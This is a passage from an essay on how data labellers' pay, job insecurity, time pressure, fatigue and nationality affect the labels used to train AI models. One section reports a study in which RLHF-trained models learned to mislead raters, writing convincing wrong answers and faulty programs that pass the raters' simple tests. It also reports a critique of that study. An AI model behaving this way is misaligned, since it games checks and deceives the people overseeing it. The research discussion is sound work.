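Finally, the platforms' instructions warned that raters who gave poor answers would lose both the task and the pay for it. All the platform workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed said they had often lost access to tasks because of their scores. Some lost their whole account. The platforms paid out only once a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, so anyone they expelled before then lost that money. Juan, who worked on Workerhub, said his accuracy was high and he never learned why it had expelled him. He could have asked in the platform's chat channel, but he believed that asking questions there also got people banned.

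At Sama, the penalty for low scores was the end of a contract. Most workers told Muldoon and colleagues that their contracts ran for one or three months, and one said that renewal was "purely based on the scores". Workers Sama did not need went "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another project, sometimes for months.

### A disagreement about hate speech

Gonzalo, a Venezuelan on Workerhub, had to decide whether social media posts were hateful. He told Miceli and Posada that the instructions gave many examples, but real posts were seldom as simple, so he had to interpret the context himself. If he called a post hateful and the buyer disagreed, the buyer marked his work wrong. He said that the buyer would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but that a Latino would read it differently.

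The sentence may have met the written definition of hate speech. Miceli and Posada reproduce the definition from another hate-speech task, which covers any discrimination or negativity towards a group because of a protected attribute. They explain that such tasks generally follow the categories that American law protects, which include ethnic origin, so the sentence would seem to qualify. If Gonzalo's task used a similar definition, he learned the buyer's actual standard from how the platform marked his answers. A researcher who read only the instructions would then get the buyer's values wrong.

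The case shows how a rater's judgement can be left out of the data. Gonzalo belonged to the group that the sentence attacks, and he was paid to recognize such attacks, but to keep his score he had to mark the sentence as not hateful. He gave it as an example, so it's unclear how many such posts he saw and whether he changed his answers to suit the buyer.

### Why a rater might hide a disagreement

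Many raters could not afford to lose the work. Olivia, a Tasksource worker with diabetes, paid for her own insulin and had no other income. Workers on the Venezuelan platforms earned about $20 a week on average and said the country's minimum wage was about $1 a month. Managers at Sama said they might have 40,000 applicants at any one time and another 1,000 people on the bench. An employee who argued with an instruction knew the company could easily find a replacement.

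Arguing rarely helped. One Indian annotator, who marked roadside grass for self-driving cars, had his work rejected because he had not separated dry grass from gravel, a rule the original guidelines did not mention. He pointed out that the distinction was useless where there was a fence, since the car would never drive that close, but his superiors attributed his objection to laziness. In Buenos Aires, an annotator's question went to a reviewer, the team leader and the quality department before it reached the client, who had the final say.

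When the client can't or won't answer, raters guess. The Buenos Aires firm had more freedom than usual in a trial project for a company whose business it hoped to win. The team had to count the vehicles in video footage of a petrol station and devise the categories itself. It began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued over whether an SUV was a car. Nati, the quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

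Guessing what the client wants is harder for raters who do not know who the client is. Joan Kinyua, the president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, complained about the companies that use her work in a February 2026 interview (Kinyua 2026, *Human Capital*): "They do not know me. I do not know them." She wants to know what she is helping to build, partly because she might have useful feedback. Someone in her position can only infer the client's wishes from warnings, rejected work and what colleagues say. The label may then reflect a Kenyan's or Venezuelan's idea of what an American company wants, rather than the rater's own values or the company's.

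The same reasoning could apply to preference labels. Suppose a rater prefers Answer A, the formal reply to the son whose mother wants him home, but thinks that in 70% of such pairs the buyer would want the casual one, Answer B. If one pair in 20 is a hidden test, she meets five tests in 100 pairs. She expects to fail 3.5 of them if she answers honestly and 1.5 if she always picks the casual answer. Only five of her labels affect her score, but she can't tell which five, so the safe course is to pick the casual answer in all 100 pairs. A buyer can therefore influence many labels by checking very few.

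Checking raters against one another works differently, because it rewards them for choosing the answer they expect from each other, which may not reflect the buyer's values. Suppose six of ten raters privately prefer Answer A, but all ten expect the others to choose B. If they want to match the majority, all ten choose B, and six hide what they think. If they had expected the others to choose A, all ten would have chosen A, and four would have hidden what they thought. Agreement is perfect in both cases, so the buyer can't tell from it whether the raters share a view or are copying one another.

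Raters in Venezuela helped one another form those expectations. They wrote Spanish guides to tasks whose instructions were in English or badly translated, and shared them in online groups. The guides included translations, examples, and advice on keeping a high score and avoiding a ban. Many were meant to help raters match the majority's answers. Raters who follow the same guide may make the same mistake, and averaging their labels would not remove it.

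All this assumes that buyers check matters of taste as strictly as facts. A careful buyer might use gold labels only for clear cases, such as an answer with an obvious factual error, and not for family advice. A rater who knew that could answer honestly about the mother. But buyers sometimes test raters on preferences, as OpenAI did when it screened candidates for InstructGPT.

The closest parallel in the fieldwork comes from Clickrating, a Venezuelan platform where raters judged search engines and compared lists of search suggestions. One set of instructions began "We value your individual opinion" and asked raters to stop if they were tired. It ended with the warning that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". A rater who reads both has good reason to give their own opinion only if it seems likely to be the right one.

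### What interviews cannot measure

None of these studies measured how many labels changed. To do that, researchers would have to give the same items to similar raters with and without the checks, or ask raters privately what they thought and compare their answers with the labels they submitted. The interviews show that the pressure exists and that some raters say they yield to it, but raters could be hiding their views on one item in a hundred or on half of them.

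Much of the evidence also suggests that annotators had little disagreement to hide. Those in Buenos Aires and Sofia mostly told Miceli and colleagues that the labels were self-evident. The researchers interpret this as a sign of power, in that people accept the client's categories so completely that they no longer notice them. That may be right, but annotators who simply agreed with the client would say the same, so the interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

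Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies and workers from vulnerable groups, partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there. That makes sense for studying how control works, but it is a poor way to estimate how common such control is. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, argue more generally that buyers impose the social categories of rich Western countries on raters elsewhere, who seldom have a way to object. But they rely largely on Miceli's work and on *Whose AI Dream?*, which shares an author with their paper. They offer a theory of the pattern but little further evidence that it is widespread.

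People who agree to talk may differ from those who don't, though not always in the same direction. Sama's management invited some of the workers Muldoon and colleagues met, and provided the rooms. Those workers might be expected to praise the company, so their complaints about insecure contracts are fairly convincing. The workers recruited outside the company included people who had lost their jobs, some during attempts to form a union, and they had reasons to be harsher. In Venezuela, Miceli and Posada recruited through online workers' groups, so their interviewees were unusually likely to have seen the guides. Raters who work alone may know less about what the majority chooses.

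Much of the public testimony also comes from a few people. Oskarina Fuentes spoke to both MIT Technology Review and Rest of World about her work for Appen, and she made a video for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Kinyua and Michael Geoffrey Asia, who hold office in the Data Labelers Association, also contributed to the Inquiry. Their accounts may be accurate, but three articles that quote the same person still report only one person's experience. A survey could reach less vocal workers. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of Kenyan data workers' pay and working conditions, carried out with the association. Even a representative survey on those subjects would measure the pressure on raters but not its effect on their labels.

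Conditions can also change after researchers leave. Sama's score on Fairwork's ten-point scale rose from zero in August 2023 to five that December, after the company extended its standard contract to 12 months and dropped its screen-monitoring software. Fairwork (2025) reassessed the company and lists the changes Sama made. The accounts from April and May 2023 are therefore weak evidence about Sama today. Other companies may have changed less. Workers told Muldoon and colleagues that conditions elsewhere in the region were similar or worse.

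Some tasks depend little on the rater's values. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes Boris, a student in Yaoundé who spends his evenings in an internet café, marking pedestrians, cars and road signs for Remotasks in images of streets in the United States and Europe. He may earn 500 CFA francs (about €0.76) for four hours' work. He probably depends on the platform as much as the Venezuelans did, but he and the buyer are unlikely to disagree about how to label a car.

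### The gaps that raters fill

Instructions never cover every case, so raters have to use their own judgement. In one project in Sofia, three annotators had to label faces for a phone's facial-recognition software. The client's categories included seven ethnic groups, among them Caucasian, Latino and Korean, as well as "old man" and "old woman" for anyone over 65. The client did not explain how to recognize a 65-year-old or a Latino from a photograph. Ali, who ran the project, said "Everything is clear!" as he zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes.

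The categories in this project were in one sense imposed from above, as Miceli and colleagues argue, but the annotators decided which faces belonged in which category. The annotators were all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They also added five keywords of their own choice to every picture. None of them asked Ali a question about the task, so the client had no occasion to find out how they were deciding. If they tended to see age or ethnicity differently from Bulgarians, that difference went into the data.

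Quality checks catch raters who depart from the buyer's answer or from the majority, so they catch little when the buyer has no answer and the raters share a background. Preference rating includes many questions with no set answer, such as what duty a grown son has to his mother. If most of the pool thinks alike about this, the quality scores will look excellent, and the buyer will not notice that the data favors one view of family life.

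Raters who write text have even more discretion. Miceli and Posada found one job where raters stood in for a chatbot for a social media company. The company supplied the character's "facts, history, and characteristics" and a stock reply for questions these did not cover, and the raters had to keep the dialogue going within those limits. They worked in three-hour sessions and had to finish each conversation as fast as possible.

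Asia's job behind AI sex bots gave him more freedom, although an algorithm managed him. He told 404 Media that it moved him between personas, so he might have to be a woman for one customer and a gay man for the next. He suspected that the customers were in the United States. The algorithm assigned each persona, but he had to think up what that person would say. A model trained on those conversations would learn how a married man in Kenya imagines that a lonely American wants a stranger to talk to him.

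## Experiments on pay, time pressure and fatigue

Other researchers have changed one working condition, such as pay, and measured how the answers changed. Most of these experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and used survey questions or tasks with right answers. Few involved comparing a chatbot's replies, so they are better evidence of how carefully raters work than of which replies they prefer.

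Poor conditions can cause random error or systematic bias. Suppose that 60 of 100 attentive raters would choose Answer B, the casual reply to the son whose mother wants him to move home. If 20 of the 100 are exhausted and choose at random, B still gets about 58 votes: 48 from the 80 attentive raters and 10 from the tired ones. This random error makes the preference look weaker than it is, but the buyer still learns which answer most raters prefer. However, B gets only 48 votes and loses if the 20 tired raters all choose the longer reply, Answer A. With this systematic bias, more labels from the same pool would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong result.

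### What higher pay buys

In two experiments published in 2009, Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts for the same tasks. Workers who earned more did more work, but not better work. Mason and Watts put this down to anchoring, in which people judge what something is worth by the first figure they see. The better-paid workers thought their work deserved more, so they were no more motivated than the others. The pay scheme made a bigger difference than the amount. Workers on a quota did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate, which is roughly the scheme Remotasks used.

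In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (2021), Auer, Behrend and colleagues paid 359 Americans $0.50, $1 or $2 to fill in a half-hour questionnaire with personality scales and a reasoning test. Six weeks later they invited everyone to do it again for the same pay, twice as much or four times as much. Hourly earnings ranged from $1.11 in the worst-paid of the nine groups to $10.27 in the best-paid. This range includes both the wages of Sama's junior labellers in Kenya and the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

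To measure quality, the researchers included five attention checks in each round, such as an instruction to pick the leftmost option. They also looked for long runs of identical answers and tested whether people answered the same way six weeks later. Pay had no substantial influence on any of these measures. People who earned $2 in the first round passed slightly more of the attention checks, but the correlation was 0.16, so pay accounted for less than 3% of the variation. The groups were not strictly random, because each saw an advertisement with its own rate and people chose whether to sign up.

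Pay had a much clearer effect on who stayed. Seven of the 40 people in the worst-paid group came back for the second round, compared with 28 of 40 in the best-paid group. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports that a category-learning test offering 25 cents recruited one person in 12 hours.

Dropout can bias labels even if pay never changes anyone's judgement. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) explain that survey results are biased when people's willingness to take part is related to the answers they would give, and that labelling has the same problem. The Americans in these experiments could ignore a bad offer, but Olivia, the Venezuelan rater who paid for her own insulin, could not. A low rate may therefore have little effect on how carefully a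 given person works, but still fill the pool with people who have few other ways to earn money. If they judge an assistant's answers differently from those who turned the work down, the low rate has biased the labels.

Fear of having work rejected may also help explain why pay has a weak effect on quality. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* quotes Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, who suggest in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that even workers on a flat fee may act as if their pay depended on quality, because they believe the employer may reject bad work. If so, the low-paid groups were already working under that threat, and the experiments can't show how they would have worked without it.

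### Bonuses, penalties and pay cuts

Ho and colleagues ran randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that a bonus for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports two experiments in which the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when people did two tasks of the same type in a row, their effort and quality rose or fell with the bonus for the second task. This suggests that the Filipinos whose Remotasks pay collapsed in 2021 had more reason to become careless than newcomers who had never known the old rates. The effect might wear off over time, and the experiments, which lasted only two tasks, could not test that.

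Penalties can work too. The economists John Horton and Daniel Chen and the sociologist Aaron Shaw tested many incentives on inexpert raters. According to their summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect, but two others each raised the average score by almost half a correct answer, from 2.08 in the control group. One punished workers for disagreeing with other workers, and the other, the "Bayesian Truth Serum", asked people to predict others' answers as well as give their own. Agreement was some guide to the truth because these questions had correct answers, unlike the question about the mother.

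Clear instructions may improve accuracy more than money does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly divided 307 annotators into six groups that labelled images. Two groups worked from clear rules, two from incomplete rules and two from a vague standard. In each pair, one group received £4.50 and the other received the same plus a possible £3 bonus for accuracy. Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with a vague standard, while the bonus added 3%. The group with clear rules and the bonus got about 87% right. It was also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds an image, and took 32% longer than the group with neither.

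This fits the view that the buyer's instructions determine most of what raters do. But a clear rule is much easier to write for an image than for advice about a son's duty to his mother.

### Do Americans and Indians respond differently?

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, compared Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India at different rates of pay. They measured internal consistency, or how well a person's answers to related questions fit together. According to *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review of studies on the platform, pay made no significant difference among the American workers. The Indian workers' consistency rose when pay was above their minimum wage, but fell when it was far above it. The reviewers note that these differences were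 very small and may be due to chance.

Internal consistency is a poor test of bias, though, because a rater who always prefers the more deferential answer is perfectly consistent. Pay could change which kinds of answers Indian raters prefer without changing this measure.

Low pay may still make people rush. *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, a company blog post by Litman about 30 Mechanical Turk studies, reports that workers on low rates spent less time on each question and were more likely to abandon a task. Similarly, one worker surveyed for *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* wrote that people "will probably rush through" an underpaid task.

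Money also seems to motivate people differently in different countries. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives*, by Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues, compared how hard people in six countries worked for money and for other reasons, such as competing with or helping others. Money had a larger advantage in the United States and Britain than in China, India or Mexico. One comparison used data from an earlier experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers received $1 to press two keys in turn for ten minutes. Some earned an extra cent for every 100 presses, while others only read that most participants managed over 2,000. In another study, most Americans stopped at the minimum they needed to earn their pay, but 92% of Mexicans carried on past it, Medvedev wrote in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

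A piece rate that makes Americans cut corners may not have the same effect elsewhere. This is a reason to be careful with the pay experiments, which are mostly American, but it is little evidence that raters in India or Mexico produce worse labels. Key-pressing tasks also measure only effort, and someone can work hard and still consistently favour one kind of answer.

A study at Penn State did find signs of a shared bias among low-paid workers. *Rationalizations by low-paid microworkers raise questions of ethics, rigor* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that lower-paid workers were more likely to reduce their effort and also overestimated how important their work was. The researchers think people felt conflicted about the low wage. A rater who convinces herself that a badly paid task matters might score everything in it more generously. This would raise all the scores on a one-to-five scale,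 but in a comparison it would help both answers equally, so preference labels are partly protected against this bias.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Raters with little time may accept an answer that only looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference learning makes this happen more often in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 people through Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right, and saw a model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes each to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

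The raters judged answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version wrote each one. The researchers counted how often raters accepted a wrong answer, using only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | A reward model's score, learned from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
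| Questions about a passage | A reward model's score, learned from chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two. After training, it wrote incorrect programs that passed all the tests the students devised, and its code was harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those it wrote before training (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes. Because they tended to check programs in the same way, they tended to miss the same faults, which a majority vote would not have corrected.

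Low pay can't explain these errors. Raters of the passage questions earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour at three minutes each. They were native speakers with a financial reason to be right, yet they often accepted wrong answers. Moving the job from Nairobi to Ohio while keeping the three-minute limit would not remove the problem.

Wen and colleagues varied the model but gave everyone doing the same task the same time limit, so their experiment does not measure the effect of time pressure itself. To measure it, they would have had to give some raters three minutes and others fifteen. Their training method was also later criticized.

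In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage. Training could therefore reward an argument for being convincing, but had almost no way to reward it for being correct. They repeated one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack information too.

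The critics agree that training on human approval can in principle teach models to mislead, but their results cast doubt on how often ordinary training does this. They did not repeat the tests with people, so their work doesn't overturn the finding that raters shown these answers accepted more of the wrong ones.

### Long and confident answers

A rater in a hurry needs a quick way to choose between answers, and a confident tone is an easy one to use. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer the same kinds of request in ordinary, cautious and confident tones. Raters then marked the errors they found, without seeing the instructions that had set the tone. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, and acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased.

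| Tone of the answers | Share in which raters found factual errors | Share in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. This is systematic bias, because if raters had missed errors at random, their figures would have been too low in every row but would still have risen and fallen with the researchers'.

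The raters had good working conditions by industry standards. They were native English speakers with perfect approval records on the platform Prolific, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But at 60 pence a pair, that hourly rate means the typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers, which is less time than it takes to check many facts.

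Ordinary attention checks would not have caught the problem. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. The raters were paying attention, but they were much worse at noticing false claims in relevant answers.

The same experiment covered overall quality, which is closer to a preference label. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores most, and factual errors counted for much less. Raters also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. In the work on tone, how confident an answer sounded had a correlation of 0.68 with its overall quality rating. Hosking and colleagues can't say whether people liked answers because they sounded confident or thought good answers sounded more confident. They found that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded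 more confident than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They treat this as preliminary, because the models differed in other ways too.

For the son's question, these shortcuts favor different answers. Answer A, which favors duty, is longer and more formal, while Answer B, which favors independence, is far more confident. A tired rater who goes by length will choose A, and one who goes by confidence will choose B. Haste could therefore shift an assistant's views on family life without any rater having those views. Nobody could predict the direction just from knowing that raters were in a hurry, because it would depend on which shortcut most of them used and how the model usually phrased each kind of advice.

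### Order and fatigue

Survey researchers have long known that the form of a question affects its answers, and Eckman and colleagues report that the same is true of labelling. In one experiment, annotators called between 52% and 59% of the items offensive, and between 27% and 34% hate speech, depending on which of five versions of the task was used. Models trained on the different sets of labels differed in accuracy by only two or three points. The range for hate speech is as wide as one might expect between two groups of annotators, but here it came from the design of the task.

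The order of items also affects ratings. A judgement can drift towards the previous one (assimilation) or away from it (contrast), so after a run of rude replies, Answer B may seem rude too, or it may seem quite polite. Rating quality can also fall as a session goes on, and if every rater sees the items in the same order, the last ones are always judged when raters are most tired. Eckman and colleagues recommend a different random order for each annotator. This spreads the effects across all the items, so that what would have been a bias against particular answers becomes mostly random error, but it doesn't reduce fatigue or the influence of earlier items.

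Randomizing the order of the pairs would not help if tired raters all fall back on the same shortcut. Raters who pick the longer answer when exhausted will do so whichever pair they are shown. Randomizing which answer comes first would correct for a habit of choosing the first option, but not for a preference for length.

Earlier questions can also affect how raters judge quality. Hosking and colleagues compared people who gave an overall score immediately with people who first checked for a list of possible errors. The second group's scores followed the errors more closely. So a buyer can make raters give accuracy more weight by asking about errors before asking for the overall score. A buyer who asked about politeness first would presumably get scores that depended more on politeness.

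Short experiments probably understate fatigue. Auer's questionnaire took about half an hour, while the Kenyans labelling video for Chinese companies worked shifts of up to 12 hours. Even on Mechanical Turk, American workers who consider it their main job spend about 35 hours a week there, according to *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*. Their judgement may be quite different in the thirtieth hour than in the first.

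### When the rater asks a chatbot

Paying raters by the task gives them a reason to hand the work to a chatbot. If comparing two answers pays 20 cents, a rater who spends four minutes on each comparison earns $3 an hour. If she pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice in 30 seconds, she earns $24 an hour. Lower rates make it harder to earn a living without doing this.

Labels that raters took from chatbots would be systematically biased, because many raters would consult the same few models. Eckman and colleagues list some biases that language models share with human respondents, including a tendency to agree and a preference for the first option. Raters who used the same chatbot would agree with each other and do well on gold labels that test plain facts, so the buyer might mistake them for its best raters.

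Hiring abroad may not bring foreign values into a model if raters copy a chatbot's choices. A rater in Manila and a rater in Ohio who copy the same choice will give the same label, regardless of their upbringing, and a model trained on those labels would learn the earlier chatbot's preferences.

Survey companies already take the problem seriously. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon and others on how common AI agents are among respondents from several suppliers of online samples. Gordon works for one such supplier, Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that its respondents are human. Filling in a survey is also different work from comparing answers, so the rate of AI agents among survey respondents would not establish the rate among raters.

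To save time, a buyer may show raters a label suggested by an AI and ask them to confirm or correct it. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, people saw a table of a company's carbon emissions and a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it. In their example, the table gives 533 and the AI suggests 523. Eckman and colleagues warn that this method can introduce automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Raters who are paid by the task also have a financial incentive to accept the suggestion.

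### Insecure income

None of the pay experiments tested the effect of insecure income. Mason and Watts, Auer and colleagues, and Laux and colleagues varied the pay for one job but not the rest of people's income. Someone in Auer's 50-cent group was no poorer than someone in the $2 group, and risked nothing by not coming back. To test insecurity, a researcher would have to give some raters a guaranteed contract and others work they could lose after a few low scores. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers, including pairs on which they expected the buyer to disagree with them.

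Psychologists have separately studied whether money worries make it harder to concentrate or reason. Even a large effect would be weak evidence about preference labels, because a distracted rater may make more mistakes without siding with the mother more often than the son. The fear of losing work may also make people concentrate harder. Olivia needed the money for insulin, so she had good reason to read every instruction twice. The risk in her case is that she would work out which answer the buyer wanted and give it, which a test of reasoning would not detect.

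There is a little evidence on people's wish to please whoever pays them. The review of Mechanical Turk research reports that workers there may give more socially desirable answers than students do, meaning answers that make them look good. But workers with approval ratings of 95% or more did this less than workers with lower ratings, the opposite of what one would expect if flattering employers earned good ratings. Mechanical Turk workers also differ from students in age and employment, so the comparison with students can't show that needing money caused the difference.

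## Do raters in different countries judge the same answers differently?

To learn whether culture changes ratings, researchers have to show the same material to people in several countries. Those who have done this found clear differences on offensive language, especially about religion or sexuality, but hardly any on everyday chatbot questions. Ratings usually vary much more within a country than between countries. A small difference between countries can still matter to a company buying labels, because averaging many labels removes individual quirks but not a tendency the whole group of raters shares.

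### Offensive comments in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated about 40 English comments from the internet on a five-point scale, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region judged each of the 4,554 comments. All participants said they read and wrote English well, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed a check question.

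People in the Arab countries gave the highest average score, 1.19, and those in Oceania and the region around China gave the lowest, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. But the gap between the highest and lowest regions is less than a third of a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread.

Davani and colleagues estimate that 39.5% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between individuals, 2.9% from those between countries and 0.7% from those between regions. A single label therefore depends much more on the individual rater than on where the rater lives.

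Country matters relatively more when a buyer averages the ratings of a pool of raters from one country, because their individual differences partly cancel out. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the individual share of 39.5 shrinks to about 1 (39.5 divided by 40). The 3.6 for country and region does not shrink, because all 40 raters have it in common. The two are about equal with 11 raters, and country matters more in larger pools. This calculation assumes that the raters are a random draw from their country, which they never are, but it shows that a small share of the variation between individual ratings can become a large share of the variation in a pool's average.

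This kind of tilt matters most for toxicity filters, which block more if a pool of raters finds everything slightly more offensive. Preference labels compare two answers, so for them it matters more whether people in different countries rank the same items differently.

Davani and colleagues also tested whether instructions remove the differences. Half the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own judgement. A statistic comparing variation between regions with variation within them was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, so the definition narrowed the regional gap only modestly. A buyer's full guidelines, with examples and corrections, might narrow it more.

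### Subjects that divide countries

Using the same ratings, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) found in *D3CODE* that the regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a group defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. The regions disagreed less about comments the researchers had picked because earlier raters disagreed about them.

Rich regions sometimes sided with poorer regions against other rich ones. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender students in sport. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the regions around India and China did not. Another comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in North America, the Arab countries and the region around India found it offensive,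 while majorities in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa did not. These comments are among the most divisive of thousands of items, and a regional majority could be two people out of three, so they are only illustrations.

People from the same region did not agree with one another much either. On a measure where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, people within sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 with one another and 0.10 with people from other regions. North Americans scored 0.14 and 0.11. Davani and colleagues also gave everyone a questionnaire about moral values. People who scored higher than their compatriots on care for others rated the comments as more offensive, but the average care score of a person's country had no clear effect. A buyer who wants to predict a rater's judgements may therefore learn more from her moral views than from where she lives.

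It is also hard to predict whether a country's raters will be stricter or more lenient than others. In the 21-country study, people in China found the comments least offensive. But *Multi3Hate* (2024), which collected judgements of the same memes in five countries, found that Chinese raters called about 63% of them hate speech, compared with 51% for Americans, the lowest share. The studies used different material and asked different questions. Davani and colleagues also warn that their Chinese participants were unusually concentrated between the ages of 30 and 50. A buyer who had read only one of these studies could easily expect the wrong bias from Chinese raters.

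Some differences come from local knowledge rather than taste. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows an assistant a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral, so saying yes would be safe but tactless. Teams in six parts of Asia wrote such questions for their own users, so nobody can compare their ratings item by item. But a rater in Ohio would probably approve an answer that a rater in Taipei would reject, and a rater in Manila could just as easily miss an American taboo.

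### How many verdicts would flip

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for roughly estimating how many labels would change if raters from one country replaced those from another. The researchers showed 1,580 English posts to people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people in each country judged each post as hate or non-hate after reading a definition and examples, and the majority judgment became that country's label.

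Raters in all five countries reached the same verdict on 56.2% of the posts. On average, raters in two countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts, so replacing one country's raters with another's would change the verdict on an average of 21.2%, or about 335 posts.

That figure partly reflects chance, because a different five people from the same country would also change some verdicts. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five from all the countries combined and compared their verdicts. The average pair of countries agreed less often than these mixed groups, by 2.58 standard deviations. With 1,580 posts, one such standard deviation can't be much more than one percentage point, so the mixed groups must have agreed on between 79% and 81% of the posts.

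| Change of raters | Verdicts that flip | Posts out of 1,580 |
|---|---|---|
| Britons replace Australians | 16.3% | 258 |
| One mixed group of five replaces another (estimate) | 19–21% | 290–335 |
| One country replaces another, average of the ten pairs | 21.2% | 335 |
| South Africans replace Singaporeans | 26.0% | 411 |

Most of the flips therefore come from which five people were chosen. Changing the country adds at most about three flips per hundred posts on average. For Singapore and South Africa, the pair that agreed least, it adds five to seven. With larger groups, chance would matter less and the effect of country would be clearer.

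Even the extra flips may partly reflect how the raters were recruited, not only their culture. Lee and colleagues recruited the Australians, Britons and South Africans through the research platform Prolific, the Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Singaporeans, whose verdicts differed most from the others, through a company called Tictag. NVIDIA's data has the same problem, since its two vendors worked in different languages.

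Verdicts would also flip less often in ordinary work, because few pairs of chatbot answers would give raters as much to disagree about as these posts did. To get enough hateful posts, the researchers found 600 of the 1,580 by searching for words that people in each country use against particular groups. They think most of the disagreement came from sarcasm and from raters' own views on divisive topics.

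### Everyday questions

Researchers at Meta studied something much closer to the question about the son and his mother. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 ordinary requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four answers to each. The requests included "Help me talk to my mom".

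The researchers chose three of the four answers to represent different values. For most requests, these ranged either from traditional to secular or from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. The researchers define traditional values as including parent-child ties and deference to authority, so Answer A, the dutiful reply to the son, would count as the more traditional of the two. Translators put everything into the local language, and in India half the participants read Hindi and half English.

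The five countries gave very similar results. In each, people's choices centred on the middle of the scale, but many people leaned clearly towards one end or the other. If the son's question is typical of the 60, an Indian pool and an American pool would each split over Answers A and B in much the same way.

This is surprising, because the two scales come from research that used them to explain differences between countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the contrast disappeared because their requests were everyday and non-political. They also note that 60 requests is a small sample, and that people might judge answers to their own questions by different standards.

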